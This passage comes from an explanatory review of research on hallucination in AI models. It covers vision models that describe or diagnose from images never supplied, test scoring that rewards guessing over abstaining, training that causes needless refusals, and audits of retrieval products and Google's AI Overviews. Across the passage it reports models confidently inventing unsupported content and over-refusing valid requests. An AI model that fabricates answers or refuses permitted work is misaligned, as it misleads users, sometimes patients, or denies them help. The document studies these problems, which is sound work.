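In all these experiments, the model had the right image. *Mirage*, a Stanford University study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), tested how models respond when they have none. The researchers wrote 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", in 20 categories. They sent these without an image or further instructions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

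When asked about images that had not been supplied, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and the number of people in a crowd as 98. Asked about a tissue sample, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Three models identified an object in the sky differently, as Mars, Saturn and the Moon.

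A mirage is an unusual case of extrinsic hallucination because the source is empty and can neither support nor contradict anything.

GPT-5 classified an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor showed any uncertainty. This rule could also count general answers that describe no image, so the 60% may be somewhat too high.

Asadi and colleagues then repeated the test with a type of system prompt common in evaluations. They described the model as a helpful vision-language assistant and instructed it to "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models now answered with a mirage 90% to 100% of the time.

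The same models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the developer interface. But a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" was enough to raise the apps' rate of failing to detect them to a similar level. Such a line could easily appear by accident, for example if software counts the files a user selected and the upload then fails.

In a medical test, Asadi and colleagues also falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that it had received an image. They did this 200 times with no image attached, asking for a description and final diagnosis. The supposed images were of skin moles, heart traces, brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue samples. Some answers were "normal" and some contained no diagnosis, but diseases were more common, including heart attacks and melanoma. The request for a "final diagnosis" may have encouraged this, since people seldom ask for one when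 nothing is wrong.

### What a prompt takes for granted

The words "in this chest X-ray" and the sentence about visual evidence both imply that there is an X-ray. That sentence made the models invent more, even though it looks like a grounding instruction.

Canedo's strict prompt had the opposite effect when there were no facts to use. It described the empty source accurately, while the Stanford prompt implied something false. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison was not controlled. A grounding instruction apparently works only if the model can tell that the source is missing or unsuitable. A developer can help by stating what was supplied and what the model should do if it finds nothing.

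Asadi and colleagues also tested the effect of telling a model that the image is missing. They gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions from three collections, on microscopy, medicine and college subjects, without the pictures. They either didn't mention this or told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower on all three collections when they told the model. Among the 30 college subjects, it was lower in 23, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

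Asadi and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops when a model is told to guess because it reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that assumes it has an image also draws on hidden patterns in the test. The drop may also come from contradictory directions, since the new sentences followed an instruction to answer "based on" the image. Neither explanation is a reason to hide from a model that an image is missing, because an honest guess is more useful to a reader than a correct answer with a made-up description attached.

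Models can answer many of these questions without a picture, which is a problem in its own right, as it was when they could answer text questions without a document. The table gives accuracy without and with the images, calculated in part from the study's counts.

| Model | Microscopy | Medicine | College subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 47.9% / 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 49.6% / 68.0% |
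| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the first two collections and 25% on the third. Asadi and colleagues state that for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't support this on microscopy or medicine, where the images added 37 and 40 points. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily rely more on the text.

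They also removed every frame from two video tests. Four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy across these two video tests and four image tests. The video questions are almost all multiple-choice, so they show little about what a model would add to a written summary of a video.

In the most extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading vision-language model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how people write such questions and answers, since it could not process images.

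### Two ways to ignore a picture

A model might ignore an image it was given. Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for such cases by asking each question with and without the image. If the model gave the same answer both times in similar words, they labelled the answer mirage-like. If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer it gave with the image as grounded. A simple classifier could often distinguish the two groups using the model's internal activity while the image was present.

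Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, the model answers from patterns in the text without using visual information. In the second, it builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. Rewriting test questions to remove clues should help with the first but not the second. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test whether changing the internal representation changes the answer.

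The labels are also imperfect. A model may correctly guess that a chair is black without seeing the photo, then give the same answer when it does use the photo.

### Why ordinary training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. In training, a model receives an image and a question and has to predict the answer. A model that ignores the image makes worse predictions, but only by this amount on average:

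> cost of ignoring the image = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is. Suppose the question is always about the colour of an office chair, and 90% of the chairs are black and 10% red. Without the photo, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The photo removes all of it, so a model that ignores the photo misses 0.47 bits of information per question. If half the chairs were red, it would miss a full bit, and if 99% were black, only 0.08. The more predictable the answers are from the questions, the less a model gains by learning to use the photo.

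A second gap is that the training data always contain a suitable image, so training never shows the model what to do without one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it had received the most likely image for the question. Images often end up in medical collections because they show a disease, which would explain why so many of the invented diagnoses are serious.

One of their experiments fits this account well. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B further training on ordinary questions with the right images, and then tested it with blank and wrong images. Its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%.

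### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose including unsuitable images in training. Their method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than other images. The second pairs each question with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray, and one of a different kind. The model learns to answer when it has the right image and to decline otherwise.

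They measured mirages with a judge that had information about what the supplied picture showed, so a correct description of the wrong picture did not count as a mirage. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the mirage rate on unsuitable images fell from 45–88% before training to 3–18% afterwards. Human annotators who checked the judge found that it labelled too many answers as mirages, so all of these rates are probably too high.

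The table shows where the improvement came from for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as an average over four training runs.

| Image supplied | Mirages or refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 73.9% mirages | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different kind | 23.7% mirages | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | 37.5% mirages | 24.4% |
| Right image | 2.6% needless refusals | 14.8% |

The training almost eliminated mirages on black images, but helped much less with a wrong image of the same kind. A wrong image is the most dangerous case in a hospital, where someone might attach another patient's X-ray.

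The drawback is over-refusal. Needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs, which differed only in their random starting point. In one run, another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44% of the time even when given the right image, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

The earlier calculation for GPT-5 mini's refusals also applies here. If a made-up answer is as bad as a needless refusal, the training does more good than harm for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when more than about 26% of the images are unsuitable. In most uses, the share is far lower. If a made-up answer is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 3%.

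Ahmed and colleagues also tested which part of the training matters. When they taught the model to refuse unanswerable questions about suitable images, its mirage rate was still 77%. Training with black images alone fixed the problem only for black images. The model evidently needs training on the kinds of unsuitable input it will meet. The training did carry over to a separate test with its own wrong images, where the mirage rate fell from 38% to 5% with almost no change in accuracy.

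As an alternative that needs fewer resources, Ahmed and colleagues tested several instructions on the same model with a smaller set of questions. A dash means they do not give the figure.

| Method | Mirages on unsuitable images | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Told to answer directly | 89.9% | – |
| Told to abstain if the image does not fit | 7.0% | 38.0% |
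| Told to check first whether the image fits | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| One of the trained models | 6.0% | 29.2% |

The instruction to answer directly doubled the mirage rate. Many developers ask for short answers without explanation because a program has to read them, but such answers leave little room for a warning that something is wrong with the picture. The instruction to abstain removed most of the mirages but also led to refusals of more than a third of the good requests. The same problem occurred with GPT-5 mini on the Balzac novels, to a lesser degree.

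### Checking the image before releasing an answer

A developer can add a check before the model without changing the model itself. Ordinary software can easily detect a missing image by counting the attachments, and it can recognise a black image from its pixels. Checking whether a normal picture fits the question is harder.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, use CLIP, a separate program that can compare pictures with text. CLIP processes an image in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the detector compares every patch of the image with the question and averages the ten best matches. If the question is about a lamp and the photo contains one, the match should grow stronger in the later layers. The detector combines four measurements into a single score:

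> score = 50% final match + 25% late-layer match + 15% increase from early to late layers + 10% slope

If the score is too low, the system declines to answer. The method needs no training, and it works with any vision-language model because it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

The test used 19,004 pairs of questions and images from ten subject areas. A quarter of the pairs had the right image, and the rest had a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of a different kind. Miah and colleagues divide the number of mirages by all the pairs, including those with the right image, so even a model that never declined to answer would have a mirage rate of only 75%. The percentages below are based only on the pairs with unsuitable images, so they are a third higher than the published ones.

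Without a check, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer for 76% of the unsuitable images, Kimi K3 for 92% and GPT-5.4 for 97%. The problem therefore persisted in models newer than those in the Stanford study. However, the judge only looked for signs of uncertainty, so a model that correctly described the wrong picture also failed. By this measure Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 98% of the unsuitable images, whereas Ahmed and colleagues, whose judge knew what was in the picture, put the same model at 45%. Their questions and prompts were not identical, but most of the gap probably comes from the judge.

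The detector let through 10% of the unsuitable images. A larger system that adds other signals, including the model's own assessment of whether the image fits, let through 8% to 10%. The whole process took 2.8 seconds per question instead of 2.7.

These numbers understate how often suitable images are rejected. The detector sorts each pair as suitable, unsuitable or blank, and gets 83.5% of them right. Of the 16.5% it gets wrong, 7.5 points are images it wrongly accepted, and most of the other 9 points must be suitable images it rejected. Since suitable images make up only a quarter of the test, it may have rejected as many as 36% of them. The best version of the larger system rejected at most about 21%.

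Strong models can do much of this screening themselves. When Miah and colleagues asked each model to classify the image before answering, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 15% of the unsuitable images and GPT-5.4 accepted 24%. Claude's classifications were right 88% of the time, about as often as the larger system's. Weaker models did badly, and Gemma 3 4B still accepted 81%. The comparison across layers may also be unnecessary, because the final match alone did nearly as well as the full score.

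For videos, the detector uses only the first frame. It did well on the video and multi-image questions in this test, but a clip that opens with a title card could easily cause an error.

Its weakest results were on chest X-rays. In one collection, it did no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another patient's. Many of the mirages that remained after the training by Ahmed and colleagues were also on chest X-rays. Neither method replaces comparing the patient number on the image with the one on the request.

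## Training incentives and measurements inside the network

According to Ahmed and colleagues, vision-language models describe missing pictures partly because training never shows them what to do when a picture is missing. Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about text, that models guess because training and testing reward guessing.

### Facts with no pattern behind them

Kalai and colleagues prove that after pretraining, the first stage of training, a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are about right on average, which pretraining tends to ensure.

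Grammar and spelling follow patterns that a model can use to tell correct text from errors, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This is because the share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how often the model will need a fact it has never seen. Country capitals appear often in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

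Like a person's birthday, the name in the Meyer sentence can't be inferred from a pattern. A model that has learned to name the previous head of an office therefore has to guess who it was.

### When guessing pays

Later stages of training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining earns 0. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

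> score for answering = p − (1 − p) × k

Answering is better than abstaining if this is above zero, so if p is greater than k × (1 − p). Rearranged, the condition is

> p > k ÷ (k + 1)

If k is 0, the threshold is 0, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than "I don't know". If k is 4, the threshold is 4/5. A model that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if it answers, so it should answer. A model that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so it should abstain.

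Most tests set k to 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses has an advantage. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful. This evidence doesn't show how much any company's choices depended on the tests.

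The same team, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), tested the idea on recent models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked four models 4,326 short factual questions without documents. They report that GPT-5 answered 49% correctly and 44% wrongly, and declined 7%. With k = 4, it would score 0.49 − 4 × 0.44 = −1.27 points per question, far worse than if it never answered.

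They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Stating the scoring rule in the question can evidently make a model guess less. With a rule equivalent to k = 1, including it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models remained much too confident, however, and all four still scored below zero under rules equivalent to k = 3 and k = 9, even when the question included the rule.

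### True answers that the source doesn't support

This argument counts an answer as right if it is true, whether or not the memo mentions it. If a model assigns a 99% probability to Lyon being in south-eastern France, saying so earns an expected 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95 points, even when a wrong answer loses four points (k = 4). A penalty for false answers therefore discourages the Meyer sentence but not the France sentence.

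To discourage both, the grader would have to check each claim against the memo. The relevant probability would then be that the memo supports the claim. A model can assign a probability near 1 to Lyon being in France and near 0 to the memo supporting that claim, in which case it would lose 4 points for adding the remark.

The argument also concerns questions that need an answer, and the user didn't ask where Lyon is. A test that grades only the requested answer neither rewards nor penalizes an unrequested remark. Reference summaries that contain facts missing from the source document, like those in XSum, are a more direct reason for a model to add such remarks.

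### A neutral prompt as two possible requests

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, may help to explain why a model adds facts that it has no need to add. "Summarise this memo in one sentence" could mean "report this text" or "tell me about this subject". Suppose that a model adds an outside fact 2% of the time when it follows the "report" reading and 60% of the time when it follows the "subject" reading. If w is the weight on the "report" reading,

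> chance of an added fact = w × 2% + (1 − w) × 60%

If w is 80% with a neutral prompt (odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "report this text"), the chance of an added fact is 1.6% + 12% = 13.6%.

If people write "using only information in the memo" 50 times as often when they want a report, adding those words to the request raises the odds that they want one from 4:1 to 200:1. A permissive sentence 50 times as common in the other kind of request would shift the odds by the same factor in the opposite direction.

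| Prompt | Weight on "report this text" | Chance of an added fact |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 13.6% |
| With a grounding instruction | 99.5% | 2.3% |
| Permissive | 7.4% | 55.7% |

Under these assumptions, an instruction helps most when the request is ambiguous without it. A model that already gave the "report" reading a weight of 99% would add facts 2.6% of the time, and no instruction could bring that below 2%, because that 2% represents slips unrelated to how the model interprets the request.

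These weights are not measurements, and real instructions have effects that this account leaves out. For example, one of the image prompts seems to have led to more invented objects by making captions longer.

### How source and memory meet inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vector through a stack of layers that each add something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a score for every possible next token.

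Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add information to the vector the model keeps for each token. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and adds a blend of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Some heads, called copying heads, mostly carry tokens forward so that the model can repeat them. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It compares the vector there with many stored patterns and adds another vector for each match. Researchers generally regard feed-forward layers as the main store of parametric knowledge.

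Source and memory compete in the sense that both contribute to the same score for each possible next word. Suppose the summary has reached "Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office", and the next word could be "from", which leads to the starting date, or "in", which leads to France. In this example, which uses made-up numbers, the attention heads add 2.0 to the score of "from" and 0.2 to that of "in", because the memo contains the date. The feed-forward layers add 0.5 to "from" and 1.5 to "in", because they associate Lyon with France. The totals are 2.5 and 1.7, so the model writes "from". If the attention heads contributed half as much, the totals would be 1.5 and 1.6, and the model would write "in".

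### Measuring the two contributions

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure each side of this competition in Llama 2 7B by calculating two scores for every token in the model's annotated responses from RAGTruth.

- **External context score.** For each attention head, they take the 10% of source tokens with the highest weights and average their vectors from the last layer. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the vector of the current token, which is 1 if the two point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.
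- **Parametric knowledge score.** They convert the vector into next-token probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward layer. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, so it is high if the layer changed the prediction a lot.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones. The heads with the strongest link to hallucination tended to be copying heads. The later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores in hallucinated responses. Some of these differences may come from the tasks, since RAGTruth's business descriptions contain hallucinations far more often than its summaries do.

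To test for a cause, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention weights of 32 copying heads with random ones and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Each change reduced the probability of faithful responses more than the same change to neighbouring heads or layers did. So these components matter for producing faithful text. But a tenfold increase is drastic, and the test doesn't show that a milder version of the same imbalance caused the hallucinations in the collection.

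When Llama 2 7B hallucinated, the passage that received the most attention was the relevant one in 77.5% of cases, as rated by GPT-4o. The model had usually found the right passage but lost the information before answering, which complicates the idea that memory simply overrides the source.

The other result is that the feed-forward layers contributed less on questions the model could also answer correctly without the source than they did in hallucinated responses. The knowledge score therefore can't simply measure recalled facts. It may partly reflect guessing, which would fit the low share of possibly true additions among RAGTruth's errors. The score probably describes the Meyer sentence better than the France sentence. Sun and colleagues call both scores intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

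Combined, the two scores can detect hallucinations. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On RAGTruth, the better of two versions of the method reached 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. The best competing methods reached 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71, so the gain is real but small. (Trials of damping the memory layers as a remedy come later.)

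### Asking a model where its answer came from

A user could also ask the model whether an answer came from the document. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the model's reply. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" After each model answered, they had it label the source of its answer as either "context" or "knowledge".

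If the document says that the capital of France is Tokyo, the model answers "Tokyo" and reports "context". If the document is about Canada, it answers "Paris" and reports "knowledge". The main prompt instructed the models to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted their own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. Because this prompt allowed both sources and set their order of priority, the experiment doesn't show which source a model prefers under a neutral prompt.

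When a model reports the source of its answer, it might reread the document or rely on information stored while it was answering. Afendulev and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities because a transformer stores vectors, called keys and values, for every token it has processed. Attention heads use this cache instead of processing the text again. The stored vectors for a question also depend on the document before it, so the same words can have different vectors in two conversations.

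Researchers let the model answer, replaced part of its cache with the same part from another conversation, and then asked it about the source. The table shows how often the model's report changed to match the other conversation.

| Part replaced after the answer | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Question, from "context" to "knowledge" | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 14.2% |
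| Question, from "knowledge" to "context" | 86.6% | 90.6% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Question and answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing the document never changed the report, although the models could quote the new document when asked. Replacing the question worked unevenly, and in the two larger models it worked well in only one direction. Replacing the question and answer together always changed the report, even though their wording stayed the same. With longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, replacing both still changed the report in at least 97% of cases.

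The report therefore depends on a trace from when the model answered, not on rereading the document, but it may still be inaccurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only conversations in which the original answer and report were as expected, so their results can't show how often models report the wrong source. The trace might also record only that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it.

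They also changed the values stored in the cache. They calculated how these values differ, on average, between conversations with a supporting document and conversations with an irrelevant one. They then added or subtracted twice this difference as the model read a new question and wrote its answer, to push it towards the document or towards its memory while the prompt told it to do the opposite. Pushing towards memory switched 71% of OLMo 3 7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3 8B's from the document's answer to the remembered one. Pushing towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's the other way. Random changes of the same size switched at most 4% of answers, except that they switched 24% of OLMo's from the remembered answer to the document's.

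Afendulev and colleagues gave models the same false document under two prompts, one favouring the document and one favouring memory, and compared the stored values. They then subtracted the difference that the two prompts made with an irrelevant document. The result resembled the difference between supporting and irrelevant documents, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.57, whereas unrelated directions in such large spaces would be close to 0. An instruction to trust the document may therefore affect a model in partly the same way as a document that contains the answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two small models and very short answers.

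### Reading support from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors, called hidden states, as input. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes to detect unsupported text in the output of Llama 2 13B on three tasks: summarising news, replying in a conversation using a given sentence, and describing restaurants from data. Annotators marked the unsupported words in each response. The probes then learned to use the hidden states of a response's tokens to predict whether the response contained any unsupported words.

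The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination with the share of hallucinated responses that the method flags.

| Task | Responses with a hallucination | Random guessing | Expert annotator | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 28% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Conversation | 70% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 54% | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

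The score of 0.94 in the conversation task is less impressive than it looks, because most of the replies contain a hallucination and even guessing scores well. The probe beat an expert who judged the same responses, but it had learned from thousands of labels by the annotators whose judgements defined the right answer, so some of its advantage may come from learning their habits.

Extrinsic hallucinations, which add information to the source, were easier to detect in every layer than intrinsic ones, which contradict it. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that additions occur when the model fails to retrieve the relevant information from the source, while contradictions may come from misinterpreting it.

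The probes transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on real model errors in news summaries scored only 0.17 on summaries to which people had added errors. Each probe may have learned clues specific to its own data, and CH-Wang and colleagues accept that there may be no single signal of hallucination.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a probe that reads the hidden states of a model that did not write the response. The probe can therefore check the output of a commercial model whose internals are not public. The model it reads, called the "observer", processes the source, the question and the finished response once, without writing anything. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the response at one of the middle layers, reduces the average to 512 numbers and calculates the probability that some of the response is unsupported.

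Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth and tested it on another 2,700. Its AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 across four observer models. When they asked the same models whether any of the response was unsupported, the AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728. They tried only one wording of that question, and a better one might narrow the gap. Even so, the models' hidden states seem to contain information about support that their answers don't convey.

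Summaries were the hardest task, at 0.770 to 0.838. Mixing tasks and models with very different hallucination rates also raises the overall figures. The best observer's AUROC was 0.894 overall but averaged 0.859 across the three tasks. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which rarely hallucinated, its F1 was only about 0.40 at the standard threshold. A developer would need to set a new threshold for a model with a different error rate.

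### Why a readable signal may not be a cause

A probe can succeed even when the hidden states it reads played no part in writing the response, so its success doesn't show that a model "knows" it is adding something and does so anyway. In the observer experiment, the observer's hidden states predict whether the response is supported, although another model had already written it. CH-Wang and colleagues found much the same when they passed Llama 2 13B's responses through the 7B and 70B versions and detected hallucinations about equally well.

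A model that reads a source and a response as an observer will naturally represent how well they match. The model that wrote the response may do this too, but perhaps only after it has written the unsupported words. Rathmayr and colleagues found almost no signal in the observer just before the response began (AUROC of about 0.52), which is unsurprising because the observer had not yet seen the response.

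A probe can also rely on features that merely accompany hallucination. Response length alone predicts hallucination with an AUROC of 0.664 on the RAGTruth test. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the best probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. Length is therefore not the main explanation for the probe's performance, but another such feature could be.

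To show that an internal signal causes additions, a researcher has to change that signal in the model that is writing and then count the unsupported claims in the output. Afendulev and colleagues changed the state of the writing model, but they counted switches between two short answers. They did not test whether the same change would remove "in south-eastern France" from a summary and leave the rest intact.

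## Audits of products in use

A search engine's AI summary or a company's document assistant combines a language model with software that retrieves documents and, usually, a system prompt that users never see. Someone who types "Who will lead the Lyon office?" into such a product rarely adds a grounding instruction, and can't tell whether the company that built it has already written one.

Auditors test these products from outside by sending in questions and comparing the answers with the documents the product used or cited. This can show that a product makes unsupported claims, and how often it does so on a particular set of questions. It rarely shows whether the retrieval software, the hidden prompt or the model is responsible, because auditors usually can't change one while keeping the others fixed.

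An early audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its cited source did not support it. The products have since changed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

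### Questions that the documents cannot answer

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial RAG products in August 2026, one each from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. All three researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, one of the vendors tested.

The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions from a public test, collected one web document for each, and uploaded the same 1,000 documents to every product. A check then showed that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. They kept these 18 questions and called them canaries, because a product that answers only from the documents has to decline them. Each product received every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's figures.

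| Product | Canary trials answered | Correct answers among them | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | about 2% |
| Google Gemini | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | under 0.3% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | about 10% |

Do Rosario and colleagues count all 74 of these answers as violations, including the 45 correct ones. If the documents don't contain the answer, the model must have recalled or guessed it. Suppose an employee asks the company's document system which country the Lyon office is in, and none of the documents include this. "France" is true, but the employee will assume that it comes from the company's files. If asked who ran the office before Lena Ortiz, the same system may answer "Paul Meyer", also without support from any document. Of the 74 answers, 29 (39%) were wrong, compared with 2% to 3% of all the products' answers.

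The overall score followed the rule that Kalai and colleagues analysed, deducting 4 points for each wrong answer and for any answer to a canary. OpenAI's product came first with an average of 0.862, followed by Gemini with 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai with 0.767. The vendor's own product came last because it declined so many questions that the documents could answer. Gemini had the highest ordinary accuracy, at 96.8%. Ordinary accuracy counts a correct answer whether or not it comes from the documents, and canaries make up less than 2% of the questions.

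The products received different instructions. The researchers told OpenAI's and Google's products to rely on the documents and gave them a phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept a system message with each request, and the researchers discovered afterwards that the instruction to decline had never reached it. Two of the three products therefore had a grounding instruction in the sense used here, although the researchers describe the test as using a neutral instruction. The difference should have favoured OpenAI's and Google's products, so it can't explain why Gemini answered almost every canary. It does mean that CustomGPT.ai's low rate reflects whatever the company built into its product, while the other two rates partly reflect the researchers' prompt.

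Eighteen questions is a small sample, and asking them three times adds little information, since each product's count changed by at most one between rounds. OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai differ by about one question, which is no evidence of a real difference, but Gemini's distance from both is far too large to be chance. It is also unclear whether the answers to the canaries are absent from the whole collection. According to one passage of the study, they are, but another passage describes a check of only the document collected for each question. If one of the other 999 documents contained an answer, giving that answer would not be a violation.

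The three products ran on different models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and used different retrieval software. In the logs, CustomGPT.ai declined answerable questions 289 times, and 258 of those responses had no citations, which suggests that the search had found nothing. Gemini's search attached passages to almost every request. In their paper, do Rosario and colleagues conclude that the products follow opposite policies when there is little evidence. That is plausible, but a search that always returns something could produce much the same pattern as a model that is too willing to answer. Telling the two apart would require running the same model with both kinds of search.

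They also expect a product to invent answers about private documents if it never declines to answer, because the model has nothing correct to recall about them. They did not test this, and it isn't certain. A model may be more likely to respond that it lacks information when a name is absent from its training data, as one did when Liu and colleagues asked about an invented band.

### Google's AI Overviews

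Google shows AI Overviews, short generated answers with links to web pages, above its ordinary search results. More than two billion people see them. In November 2026, Petrova reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that about one in nine of the factual claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited pages.

The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, about half of them on sport. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of these. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into small claims and compared each one with the text of all the pages its overview cited. It reached a verdict on 98,020 claims.

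| Verdict | Share of claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page states the claim |
| Vague | 4.4% | The pages support it only in broader terms |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages disagree with each other |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts it |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page mentions it |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0% in the news. The claims were checked only against the cited pages, so this is not a rate of false claims. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of its cited pages mentioned. That claim counts as omitted even though it may well be true. Even an "incorrect" claim might be right if the cited page is wrong or out of date. In the terms used here, the omitted claims are extrinsic hallucinations and the incorrect ones are intrinsic. The ambiguous claims fit neither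 category well, since some cited page supports them.

The 11% is probably too high. One reason Xu and colleagues give is that their software did not read pages on social media and video sites, so a claim taken from a YouTube video would look unsupported. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site were supported there, the total would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%, and omitted claims would fall from 7.0% to about 2.7%.

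The second reason is that some pages changed between the search and the check. For searches on climate, most of which were about the weather, only 48% of claims had support. An overview might give the correct temperature at the time of the search, but the weather page would show a different one hours later.

Two people rechecked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98, so the judge seems to have read the captured text well. But both people saw the same captured text as the judge, so this check could not detect missing or outdated pages.

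About 58% of the overviews contained at least one claim in the last three rows. This share is higher than one in nine, the share of claims in those rows, because an overview makes 13 claims on average. If these claims were spread evenly, nearly 80% of overviews would contain at least one, so they must be concentrated in some of them.

### A much lower rate of support for health questions

Health was the best-supported category in the study by Xu and colleagues, at 94.8% of claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues found much less support in September 2026 (*Does the Citation Matter?*). They sent Google 3,610 health questions from a test of medical chatbots and received an overview for 96.4% of them. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Factual claims without a citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

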